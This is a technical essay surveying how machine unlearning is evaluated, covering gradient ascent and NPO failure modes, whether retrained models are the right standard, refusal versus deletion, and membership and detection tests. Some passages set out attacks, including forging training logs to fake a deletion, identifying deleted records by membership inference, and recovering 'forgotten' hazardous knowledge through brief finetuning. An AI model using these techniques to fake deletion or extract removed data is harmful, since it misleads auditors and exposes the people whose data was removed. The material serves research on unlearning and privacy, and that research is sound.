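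Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also say that worsening performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The bound does not prove this, because it applies only to the retrained model. A large network could memorise wrong answers to 500 images and still classify other images well, though it would be nothing like a retrained network.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' reference model. After they removed 200 random images, the reference averaged 94.0 per cent accuracy on those images and 90.7 per cent on test images over ten runs. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The reference probably started from the original model and retained information about some of the removed images.

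MNIST is a weak test of unlearning random images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that its images are so alike that original and retrained models treat a random forget set in much the same way, even when that set contains 10 per cent of the training data. A method that barely changes the original model can therefore appear successful.

### Going the wrong way from the first step

In the courier example, training would move the prediction from 12 days to 6, passing the correct value of 10, so a developer could succeed by stopping at the right moment. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a model in which no stopping point helps. It is a simplified logistic regression with an exponential loss, and it treats each feature separately.

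To see how it works, imagine a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and take the weight w that it gives to the word "delightful". There are 900 reviews in the retain set and 100 in the forget set. The word appears in 450 retained reviews and 18 forgotten ones, all of them positive, and these reviews contain no other words that the classifier uses. Each one contributes e^(−w) to the loss, so it pushes the weight up. A ridge penalty of strength 0.1 pulls the weight down. The two balance when

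w = (c/0.1) · e^(−w),

where c is the share of reviews that contain the word:

- For the original model, c is 468/1,000, or 0.468, which gives a weight of 1.289.
- For the retrained model, c is 450/900, or 0.5, which gives 1.327.
- Descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set subtract the forget set's share, so c is 0.5 − 18/100, or 0.32, which gives 1.083.

Deleting the forget set makes the word more common in the remaining data, so retraining raises its weight slightly. Ascent lowers the weight because some forgotten reviews contain the word, so every step moves the model further from the retrained one. The distance grows from 0.04 for the original model to 0.24 for the unlearned model.

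This happens when the ratio of forgotten to retained reviews is lower among reviews containing the word than it is overall. Here the ratios are 18/450, or 0.04, for the word and 100/900, or 0.11, overall. The word's ratio must also be above about 0.01 in this example, because below that too few forgotten reviews contain the word for ascent to lower its weight. In the next table, only the number of forgotten reviews that contain the word changes.

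| Forgotten reviews with the word | Original weight | Retrained weight | Weight after descent and ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.272 | 1.327 | 1.280 |
| 18 | 1.289 | 1.327 | 1.083 |
| 50 | 1.327 | 1.327 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.338 | 1.327 | No minimum |

With 4 such reviews, unlearning moves the weight in the right direction but only a small part of the way to its retrained value. With 60, the word's ratio is above the overall ratio, so retraining does lower the weight, and unlearning starts in the right direction. But unlearning then pushes the weight past its retrained value, and the weight keeps falling without limit.

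We should expect the row with 50 reviews from a random forget set, where the word is as common as in the retain set. Retraining would leave the weight unchanged, but in unlearning, descent and ascent cancel exactly and the ridge penalty pulls the weight to zero, so the classifier loses a good rule. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that near this ratio, as the ridge penalty shrinks, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights grows without limit, while the distance between the original and retrained weights goes to zero.

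The wrong-way result depends on how the ridge penalty is weighted against the loss. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues keep the penalty's strength fixed while averaging the loss over fewer reviews, so the retrained weight rises. Zhao and colleagues divide the summed loss by the original number of examples even after the deletion. With 18 forgotten reviews, this would give a retrained weight of 1.267, slightly below the original 1.289, and descent and ascent would at first move the weight in the right direction, then overshoot to 1.029. Fixing the penalty is common and reasonable, so the example is a fair warning. Under either choice, the unlearned weight ends much further from the retrained weight than the original was.

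Using averages also matters, because the same objective written with sums has ρ = 9. With the fixed penalty and 18 forgotten reviews, the minimum would be on the correct side of the original model for any ρ below 1.6. The example therefore shows that a common form of the loss can be harmful from the first step, but not that every amount of ascent is harmful.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extend the analysis to two overlapping features, with the retained examples mostly on one and the forgotten examples mostly on the other. They could not solve this case exactly, but using numerical calculations they again found a range of forget-set sizes for which the unlearning optimum lies on the wrong side of the original model. The range widens as the share of data to forget grows. They also show that alternating between ascent and descent steps gives nearly the same result as combining them, as long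 as the learning rate is small.

Chang and Khanna (2026) also find in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* that descent and ascent tend to cancel when the two sets affect the loss in similar ways. But they count unlearning as successful if the model leaves the original optimum, whether or not it ends near the retrained one.

### A mistake that fine-tuning does not repair

Developers often follow ascent with further training on the retain set to repair the damage. In the logistic model this would work, because the retain loss has a single minimum and enough training would reach it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small non-linear example in which further training does not repair the damage.

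Their classifier has two weights, a and b, and labels a number x according to the value of ax + bx². The training data has 14 examples at four positions:

| Position x | Label | Examples in training data | After deleting two at x = 4 | Net count under descent and ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

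The classifier cannot get all four positions right. The best solution for the original model misclassifies only the single example at 3, which leaves 13 of 14 correct. After two examples at 4 are deleted, the same solution is still the best, with 11 of 12 correct, so the retrained model is almost the same as the original.

Ascent on the two forgotten examples at position 4 cancels descent on the two retained examples there, so the objective behaves as if the position were empty. The best solution is now to get the example at position 3 right and ignore position 4. This solution gets all 10 of the examples that still affect the objective right, but only 10 of the 12 in the retain set, because it gets the two retained examples at position 4 wrong.

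Further training on the retain set brings those two examples back into the loss, but gradient descent stays at the bad solution because it is a local minimum, where any small change makes the fit worse. Ordinary retraining would have found the better solution.

The example is artificial. It shows which solution is optimal under the descent-ascent objective, but does not prove that every run from the original model would reach it. A developer could avoid this problem by changing ρ, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar example can be constructed for any ratio. If each forgotten example counts double, for instance, one forgotten copy cancels two retained ones.

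### Features the original model never learned

In the four-point example, the retrained model is nearly the same as the original, and unlearning makes an unnecessary change. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* constructs the opposite case, in which retraining after deleting a tiny part of the data produces a very different model.

Each example has a shortcut feature that always indicates the correct label, and two other inputs that can each be positive or negative. In the retain set, the label is positive when those two inputs have the same sign. The forget set reverses this rule. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, its two inputs are much larger than the retain set's, so that the two groups' effects cancel exactly. The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing opposes the sign rule, and the retrained model comes to rely on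 it so heavily that the shortcut's share of the model becomes negligible. The same result holds however small the forget set is.

To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to teach the model the sign rule as well as weaken the shortcut. Training on random labels for the forget set does not achieve this. With a 1 per cent forget set, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the sign rule, while in the retrained model this ratio approaches zero. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not change the unlearned model's ratio.

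Gradient ascent does better here, because raising the loss on examples that reverse the rule teaches the model the rule. At some point the model balances the two features as the retrained model does. But if the initial weights are very small or the shortcut is very strong, reaching that point takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch, which removes the reason for using ascent. The exact cancellation makes this an extreme case, and nobody knows how often real deletions come close to it.

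## Whether the retrained model is the right standard

The case against many unlearning methods rests on one inference, that a method failed if it moved the model's outputs further from the retrained model's. This inference requires three premises.

1. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget set.
2. A retrained model shows how such a model behaves.
3. The distance between two output distributions measures how far an unlearned model is from that behaviour.

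People can reasonably dispute all three, and how much the objections matter depends on why someone wants the data removed.

### Refusing instead of guessing

A retrained model that lacks the facts about a person may make them up. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, it described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a videographer or a dermatologist. A real person who had asked a company to delete their data might object to this. A safety team that wants a model to stop giving advice on dangerous pathogens doesn't want plausible guesses either. A publisher may object that a model retrained without its book could still recite passages quoted in reviews in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should be able to do the same.

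Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, therefore train models to refuse. They consider it undesirable to replace a fact with a possible hallucination, so their method, JensUn, trains the model towards answering "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. They tested it on little-known facts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any of 15 paraphrases of the question, and by this test it remembered none of them.

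A model trained to refuse will always score badly on distance from the retrained model. One of Cho and colleagues' retrained models gave the DPO model's refusal a negative log-likelihood of 72 nats, so a model that always replied with that sentence would have a KL(p‖r) of 72 nats on the question. Further training towards the refusal could not lower it.

Singh and colleagues' test has the opposite bias. Suppose a retrained model guesses an author's birthplace correctly 5 per cent of the time. If its guesses on 15 paraphrases of the question were independent, it would have a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one right, and the test would then count the birthplace as remembered. Singh and colleagues reduce the problem by avoiding yes-or-no questions, but a model that has never seen the data can still fail by luck, and one that refuses every question would pass.

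Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding information is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. They expect a retrained model to hallucinate because it lacks the evidence. But they argue that a developer who trains a model to refuse should claim to have suppressed an answer, not to have deleted data. This is a good reply because a refusal is weak evidence about what the model still contains. Cho and colleagues' DPO model, for example, refused some questions but answered others correctly.

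*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to measure ignorance by counting refusals. It tests models on about 1,200 questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. Its automatic detector counts phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, but it also counts a sentence that begins with "No", which could be a confident answer.

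*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) counts both invented answers and refusals that hide intact knowledge as failures, and calls the alternative "honest ignorance". Its method lowers the probability of the words containing the answer, and separately trains the model to refuse by imitating a copy prompted to act ignorant. On three models that take images and text, the method was among the best at both forgetting and refusing.

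The conflict between refusal and retraining may also come partly from the benchmark. Every question in TOFU's retain set has a confident answer, which probably teaches the retrained model to guess. If a developer had trained the model to admit ignorance about people it doesn't know, the retrained model would probably refuse too, and refusing would then bring the unlearned model closer to it.

For hazardous knowledge, the usual reference may be the wrong one. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, and the developer can identify only 100 of the 10,000 documents that taught it the subject. A model retrained without those 100 documents, the usual reference, would score 79 per cent. A model retrained without all 10,000 would score 25 per cent by guessing. If unlearning lowers the original model's score to 25 per cent, it moves the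 model from 1 point away from the usual reference to 54 points away, but it does what the developer wanted.

Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar point about differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. Deleting one example then requires practically no change to the model, but removing a concept requires a large one. So when the forget set is only a sample of the unwanted material, moving further from the model retrained without that sample can be a sign of success. A general skill, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set of examples to leave out, and therefore no retrained reference.

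### The Streisand effect

A model's distinctive refusal can reveal what its developer removed. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her home drew attention to it. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that when an unlearned model differs greatly from a retrained one, its unusual behaviour can expose the forgotten examples.

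For example, an attacker might ask a model about 10,000 obscure people, 20 of whom had their data deleted. If the model refuses to answer about 95 per cent of the deleted people and 0.1 per cent of the others, about 19 of its 29 refusals will identify someone who asked for deletion. A retrained model would treat the deleted people like any others it had never seen. A developer could hide the deletions by training the model to refuse questions about anyone obscure, but that would change its behaviour far beyond the forget set.

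*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) checks for the effect by comparing an image classifier's confusion matrices for forgotten and test images from CIFAR-10. These matrices count how often the classifier gives each label to images of each class. They gave no extra hint of which images the method had removed. However, a confusion matrix would not show unusually low confidence in labels that stayed the same.

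The Streisand effect matters most for private data. When a developer publicly blocks questions about nerve agents, a refusal reveals nothing new.

### Models trained in stages

Even if deletion is the aim, there is more than one retrained model to compare with. Retraining with different random seeds produces different models, so a distance needs a baseline measured between models that differ only in seed. Developers also train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction following and safety training, and the order of the stages affects the result.

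Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that an unlearning method can have at most two of these three properties:

- It is path-independent, meaning that it needs no information about the order of training.
- It achieves retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model's predictions match the retrained model's within a chosen tolerance.
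- It is local, meaning that it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent and NPO do.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose the courier company from the previous section now trains its model in two stages, on one parcel that took 10 days and another that took 16. The prediction starts at zero, and each stage minimises the squared error on its parcel plus the squared change from the previous prediction. If the 10-day parcel comes first, the prediction goes to 5 days and then 10.5. In the other order, it goes to 8 and then 9.

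The customer with the 16-day parcel then asks the company to delete their data. Retraining on the other parcel alone gives 5 days, whichever order the company used. Each step of gradient ascent moves the prediction away from 16 by a tenth of the current error.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Prediction if the company learned the deleted parcel last (days) | Prediction if it learned the deleted parcel first (days) |
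|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | −21.0 | −31.1 |
| Retrained model | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The company should stop after about seven steps in one case and five in the other. Each step multiplies the gap between the two predictions by 1.1, so after 20 steps it grows from 1.5 days to 10.1.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. They assume that:

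- training has two stages, on datasets A and B, and each stage adds a ridge penalty on changes from the previous weights;
- unlearning is gradient ascent on the squared error, with a fixed step size η and no retain loss;
- the k forget-set inputs are linearly independent, and there are at least k test inputs;
- the data come from continuous distributions, which rules out exact coincidences.

Let Δ₀ be the difference in weights between the model trained on A then B and the model trained on B then A. Let X be the table of forget-set inputs. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the forget-set labels, so after t steps the difference is

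Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)ᵗ · Δ₀.

The difference grows exponentially along the forget-set inputs and stays the same at right angles to them. The growing part is almost never zero at the start, so the two models' test predictions eventually move too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model. This conclusion would still hold if retraining in the two orders gave two different references, because the gap between the references stays fixed.

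The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Gradient ascent without a stopping point would eventually move even a single model away from its reference, because the forget-set error grows exponentially too. The theorem does not rule out stopping each model at a suitable earlier step. It covers only gradient ascent, and Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retain data, prepare for deletion during training or rely on stronger access for certified guarantees. The theorem is more useful for showing that, as in the courier example, the right amount of ascent can depend on a history that the method does not use.

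### Four orders of the same training data

The evidence for NPO and for language models is experimental. Yu and colleagues finetuned each of five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model by changing only the position of the refusal stage. They then unlearned the refusals with one pass of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

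The other three stages always came in the same order, so one retrained model could serve as the reference for all four versions. The table shows how much the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell, so a larger number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, gradient ascent | Qwen2.5 1.5B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
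| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, models forgot least when they had learned the refusals last. The order of training also affected other abilities. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on school mathematics varied by 24 percentage points between versions of Llama 2 13B and by 28 points between versions of Qwen2.5 14B.

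Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two phrasings of an unsafe answer, in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent on one phrasing. Both phrasings became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted phrasing first.

Yu and colleagues did not compare these models with a retrained one, so the results show how far the versions moved apart, not how far each was from its target. Some of the differences existed before unlearning. But two versions of Llama that started with nearly identical predictions diverged within a few steps, which is good evidence that the same method can have different effects on models trained on the same data.

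The retrained model can still be the right target. A developer who knows the training order can retrain in that order without the forget set and measure how far the unlearned model is from the result. If nobody knows the order, it may be unclear which retrained model to use. Yu and colleagues' findings are a reason not to promise that a method based only on the forget set will match retraining for every model it is applied to.

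### The same model from different data

A model could match a retrained one exactly and still have learned from the forget set. In the earlier courier example, parcels that took 9, 11 and 16 days gave a prediction of 12 days. Parcels that took 10, 12 and 14 days would give the same prediction, so nobody can tell from the prediction alone whether the company used the 16-day parcel.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extend this idea to neural networks. They imagine a company that must prove it trained without a certain example by showing a log of its weights and data batches. Instead of retraining, it "forges" each step that used the example:

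1. It samples data points from the rest of the training set.
2. It forms many candidate batches from them.
3. It picks the batch whose average gradient gives almost the same update as the original batch, and writes that batch into the log.

The weights stay the same, but the forged log describes training without the deleted example. For a small classifier trained on MNIST with batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. Thudi and colleagues also prove that if two datasets are random samples from the same distribution, the probability of forging an update within any given tolerance approaches 1 as the batches get larger. They conclude that closeness to a retrained model cannot define unlearning, and that a company can support its claim to have unlearned data only by letting outsiders audit the algorithm it ran.

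Later work makes forgery look less practical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the tiny errors that arise when someone honestly recomputes a training step. If a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times as large as the largest error from honest recomputation, or 100 times as large in a low-precision number format, so an auditor could easily detect it.

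Replacing a single example was harder to detect because the rest of the batch stayed the same. In the low-precision format, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than honest error. This case applies when one person asks for deletion, although the forger would have to succeed at every step that used the example. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen data point has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data.

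These replies concern forged logs, and Thudi and colleagues are still right that the final weights alone cannot prove which data a company used. This limits what a small distance from the retrained model can prove, but the argument against unlearning methods is based on a large distance. A model far outside the range of retrained models does not behave like one, however it was trained.

If an unlearning method produces the same distribution of models as retraining, someone who obtains the weights can't use them to tell whether the company deleted the data or never had it. But a regulator who wants to know whether the company carried out a deletion still needs records of the process.

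*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a test of statistical independence that doesn't require a retrained model. It then proves that passing this test, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense. Auditors therefore get an easier test, but the retrained model remains the underlying standard.

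### Large harmless distances and small harmful ones

The remaining premise is that output distance measures the differences from the retrained model that matter. Suppose a retrained model answers a question by guessing A, B or C about 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the time, respectively. It refuses and begins its answer with "Sure," one time in a million each, and gives the deleted answer one time in a trillion. The table compares four unlearned models with this retrained model.

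| Unlearned model | KL(r‖p) (nats) | KL(p‖r) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 99.9% of the time | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Guesses correctly distributed, but 99.9% begin with "Sure," | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Gives guess A 99.8% of the time, B and C 0.1% each | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gives the deleted answer once in 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The model that begins its answers with "Sure," is as far from the retrained model as the one that refuses, though few users would care about the extra word. The model that leaks the deleted answer is by far the closest to the retrained model. Someone who asked it the question 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the deleted answer at least once, but a sample of 100 responses, as in FADE, would miss it 90 per cent of the time.

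A seed baseline helps judge the larger distances, but it would not reveal the leak, because retrained models would probably differ from each other by much more than 0.02 nats.

FADE adds the two KL directions together, but reporting them separately shows more clearly what changed. In the table, the model that settles on guess A has mainly lost alternatives, which raises KL(r‖p). The refusing model has also added something new, which raises KL(p‖r).

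The directions still cannot distinguish a refusal from "Sure,", but measuring the distance on several data sets might. Cho and colleagues suggest computing FADE on the retain set as well, to detect damage to the model's other knowledge. If the model begins every answer with "Sure,", the distance will also rise on the retain set and on questions about people it never saw, so the habit doesn't reveal which data was deleted. If the distance rises only on the forget set, the model may have a Streisand problem. Detecting a rare leak requires trying to extract the answer directly, since any average can hide it.

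### Which purposes favour which standard

The retrained model is the better standard when someone has a claim to the removal of particular data. A close match to it protects a person who asks for deletion, because the model loses what it learned from their data and does not reveal that they asked. The standard is also stronger for a developer who must remove the influence of unauthorised reasoning traces, because refusals would not show whether the model had lost the general skill it learned from them. In both cases, a distance from the retrained model that grows well beyond the seed baseline is strong evidence of failure, provided that harmless changes in wording have been ruled out.

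Reliable refusal is a better standard than similarity to the retrained model when the harm comes from the output itself. This applies to instructions for making weapons, to copyrighted passages that the retain set also quotes, and to private facts where a wrong guess could hurt someone. In these cases, a large distance from the retrained model is not a flaw. Developers should test whether the refusals survive rephrased questions and whether the knowledge is still recoverable.

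Some outputs in Cho and colleagues' experiments fail under either standard. A model that answers "narratives" over and over neither behaves like a retrained model nor gives the user a useful refusal. The disagreement is mainly about methods such as DPO. Their refusals are poor evidence of deletion, but may be what a developer wants if they reliably keep the answer from users.

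## What evidence an unlearning claim needs

A developer who says a model has unlearned something could mean several different things, and evidence for one claim may not support another. The table lists four common claims, with tests that support each one and results that are not enough to establish it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer gives this answer | Many sampled responses to many phrasings of the question, none containing the answer | High forget loss; good forget quality; a small output distance |
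| It behaves as if it never saw the data | Output distance from retrained models before and after unlearning, compared with the seed baseline | High forget loss; low forget accuracy; a matching truth ratio; a membership test near chance |
| Nobody can tell whose data was removed | Failed membership attacks tailored to each record and aimed at the most memorised records | A membership test near chance on average; consistent refusals |
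| The knowledge cannot be recovered | Failed recovery attempts by capable testers, with a retrained model for comparison | Zero forget accuracy; a small output distance |

Testing whether a model still gives a deleted answer requires no retraining, but it does require many samples. If the model gives the answer once in 100 tries on average, 300 independent samples will miss it about 5 per cent of the time. So 300 responses without the answer are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples. In both cases, the result covers only the kinds of question the developer asked.

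The claim that nobody can recover the knowledge is the hardest to support, because a failed attempt rules out only one way of recovering it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models that appeared to have forgotten their data often returned to their original behaviour after brief further training. Other models with similar scores did not recover, so the scores could not distinguish the two outcomes.

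Even exact retraining may not protect removed data if outsiders can still use the original model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts removed data using outputs from both the original and retrained models. A developer who has already released the original weights therefore can't claim that the removed data is safe from extraction, however good the new model is.

### Membership tests for individual records

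Hayes and colleagues distinguish population membership attacks, which apply one rule to every record, from per-example attacks, which use a separate rule for each record. A population attack might, for example, flag any image on which the model's confidence is above a certain level.

Suppose that after unlearning, the log-odds of each photograph's correct label are lower by 1 than in a model that never saw the photograph. The log-odds vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 3, because some photographs are much easier to classify than others. For any one photograph, they vary between training runs with a standard deviation of only 0.5. If both variations are normally distributed, using the best single cut-off for all photographs to tell the two models apart gives the right answer 57 per cent of the time, which looks close to chance. Using a separate cut-off for each photograph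 gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time.

Hayes and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on image classifiers:

1. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images.
2. For each classifier, they chose 40 random forget sets of 200 images from one class and unlearned each set separately. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method.
3. They used half of these models to estimate each image's typical log-odds in models that had unlearned it and in models that had never seen it, with 128 models of each kind.
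4. They attacked the other half by checking which of the two estimates better fitted the model's output for each image.

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, SCRUB and one that encourages sparse weights, the population attack was right less than 55 per cent of the time. An evaluator who used only that attack would conclude that little private information remained. The per-example attack almost always did better, even though the population attack was trained on labelled outputs from the model it was attacking. Hayes and colleagues found a similar difference with the language model PaLM 2.

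More recent experiments by Naderloui and colleagues suggest that the choice of records matters more than that of per-example attack. They compared their attack with their reimplementation of Hayes and colleagues' attack on classifiers that had unlearned images with SCRUB. The table's last column gives the share of unlearned images that each attack identified while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen images.

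| Images attacked | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Unlearned images identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from one class | Hayes and colleagues | 53.8 | 1.1 |
| Random images from one class | Naderloui and colleagues | 53.3 | 1.7 |
| Highly memorised images | Hayes and colleagues | 62.8 | 8.6 |
| Highly memorised images | Naderloui and colleagues | 65.5 | 11.8 |

Hayes and colleagues' attack had an identification rate of 1.1 per cent on random images and 8.6 per cent on highly memorised ones. The newer attack reached only 1.7 per cent on the same random images. In the experiments on highly memorised images, the forget set also contained barely memorised images. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over such a mixture leaves the memorised images insufficiently unlearned.

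An unlearning method can hide membership without making the model behave like a retrained one, so the two are separate claims. The sparse-weight method hid membership fairly well on highly memorised images, where the newer membership attack was right only 54.4 per cent of the time and identified 1.4 per cent of the unlearned images. But when Naderloui and colleagues tried to tell whether an output came from the unlearned model or from a model trained without the image, they were right 81.1 per cent of the time.

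The unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set would not have revealed this difference. In a related experiment, the unlearned model scored 57.5 per cent on the forget set and the retrained model scored 59.5 per cent. But on highly memorised images that the unlearned model was supposed to keep, it scored 45.1 per cent, against the retrained model's 96.2 per cent.

These tests require a lot of computation. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 images with their attack takes about 36 times the computation of training one classifier, and that the earlier attack takes about 270 times. That is feasible for small classifiers, but few developers could do it with a large language model.

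### Detecting that unlearning took place

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's responses reveal that its developer applied unlearning, even on unrelated subjects. They trained classifiers to distinguish original models from unlearned ones. Their poster describes tests of NPO and of RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. The prompts came from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and from MMLU, a general-knowledge test used as the unrelated material.

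The classifiers could exceed 90 per cent accuracy even on unrelated prompts. The traces were clearer in the models' internal activations than in their text, so someone who could only chat with a model would find them harder to detect.

Detection accuracy also varied a lot between models and was generally higher for larger ones. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists 96 per cent for Yi-34B but only 54 per cent for Zephyr-7B, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The headline figure of 90 per cent therefore does not apply to every model.

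Detecting such a trace does not prove that unlearning failed by the retraining standard, because a retrained model would also differ from the original, and a classifier might learn to detect that difference too. A more relevant test of whether the model behaves as if it never saw the data would be to train the classifier to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

Identifying the forgotten examples is a more serious privacy problem. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested four unlearning methods on 258 language models in a range of settings and identified examples in the forget set with 99 per cent accuracy in the best case. This shows that the Streisand effect is a real risk for language models.

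### Evidence without a retrained model

The most direct substitute for retraining a large model is to test the deletion on a smaller one. The developer can retrain the small model with several seeds, measure the distance to these retrained models before and after unlearning, and use the results to choose a method and a stopping rule for the large model.

This assumes that the method behaves similarly at both scales. Two findings give reason to doubt that. Yu and colleagues found that training order affects forgetting, so the rehearsal should follow the same order of training stages. Chen, Pal and colleagues found that larger models show clearer traces. Trials at several sizes would at least show whether the distance grows with scale.

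#### Correcting for the rest of the finetuning

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, propose a score called DCUE (Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation). It is designed for a company that finetuned a public model on private data and now wants to remove some of that data. It replaces the retrained model with the public model from before finetuning:

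1. Use a language model to pick out the words that decide whether each answer is correct, such as "Historical Fiction" in the TOFU answer about Carmen Montenegro.
2. Record the probabilities that the public model and the unlearned model give to those words on the forget set, and calculate the KS statistic between the two groups of probabilities.
3. Do the same on validation questions that were not part of the finetuning data.
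4. Subtract the validation statistic from the forget-set statistic, treating a negative result as zero, and convert the difference to a p-value.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of finetuning on the retain set, an effect that a retrained model would also have. A p-value near 1 counts as successful unlearning.

DCUE assumes that the forget data appeared only in the finetuning, that the public model is available, and that the developer has suitable validation data, which should resemble the training data but need not match it exactly. These assumptions fit a company that finetuned Llama on its customer records, but not a request to remove text from Llama's pretraining data.

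Miao and colleagues checked the approximation against p-values calculated with real retrained models. They scored both the original and the retrained model with each of 100 random validation sets. The two kinds of p-value agreed closely, with one outlier in 200 comparisons for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama-2-7B. This is good evidence that DCUE can distinguish no unlearning from perfect unlearning, but the check did not include models that have overshot.

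For those models, the subtraction can give the wrong answer. Suppose the public model is 0.2 from both the retrained model and the unlearned model on the KS statistic. Subtracting gives zero, but the unlearned and retrained models could be up to 0.4 apart if their probabilities moved in opposite directions. A collapsed model could also get a nearly perfect score. If it gave the important words almost no probability on any question, the KS statistic would be close to 1 on both the forget set and the validation set, and the difference would be close to zero.

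A low DCUE score is therefore better evidence of failure than a high score is of success. All six methods that Miao and colleagues tested had low scores. On the largest forget set with Llama-2-7B, the score was about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the original model and 3 × 10⁻⁴² after SimNPO, the best method, compared with 1 for the retrained model. SimNPO's score was almost 700 million times the original model's, but by the usual large-sample formula, the underlying KS statistic had fallen by only about a tenth.

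#### Looking for unusual representations

The M4 measure in Cosma and Finke's RULER ranks how closely forgotten records resemble retained ones. It needs only the unlearned model's weights and the two sets of records, but it relies on memorisation changing the distances between representations, which may not always happen.

It also assumes that the average rank should be 0.50, and Cosma and Finke's own results cast doubt on this. On the Breast Cancer dataset, for example, M4 was about 0.60 after unlearning. But retrained and unlearned models had similar values within each dataset, so the departure from 0.50 probably came from the data rather than from incomplete unlearning.

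M4 seems more useful for comparing the same model before and after unlearning. For ResNet-18 image classifiers, M4 was about 0.50 before unlearning. Afterwards, it was between 0.03 and 0.16 for NegGrad+ and between 0.11 and 0.37 for SCRUB. A drop that large is a reason to suspect overshoot, but measuring the overshoot would still require a retrained model.

#### Predicting which examples will change

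Zhao and colleagues tested whether a leverage-related score, computed before unlearning, could predict where an unlearned language model would differ from a retrained one.

For each example i, they calculated gᵢ, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. Let H be an estimate of the loss's curvature. The scores are

- gⱼᵀH⁻¹gⱼ for a forget-set example j, and
- Σⱼ |gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ|, summed over the forget set, for a retain-set example i.

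A retain-set example scores highly if the updates that change the model's forget-set answers would also change its answer to that example. Calculating the full curvature of a language model takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues used a rough approximation within a LoRA adapter of 5.6 million weights. Relying on these scores means assuming that this small part of the model is representative of the rest.

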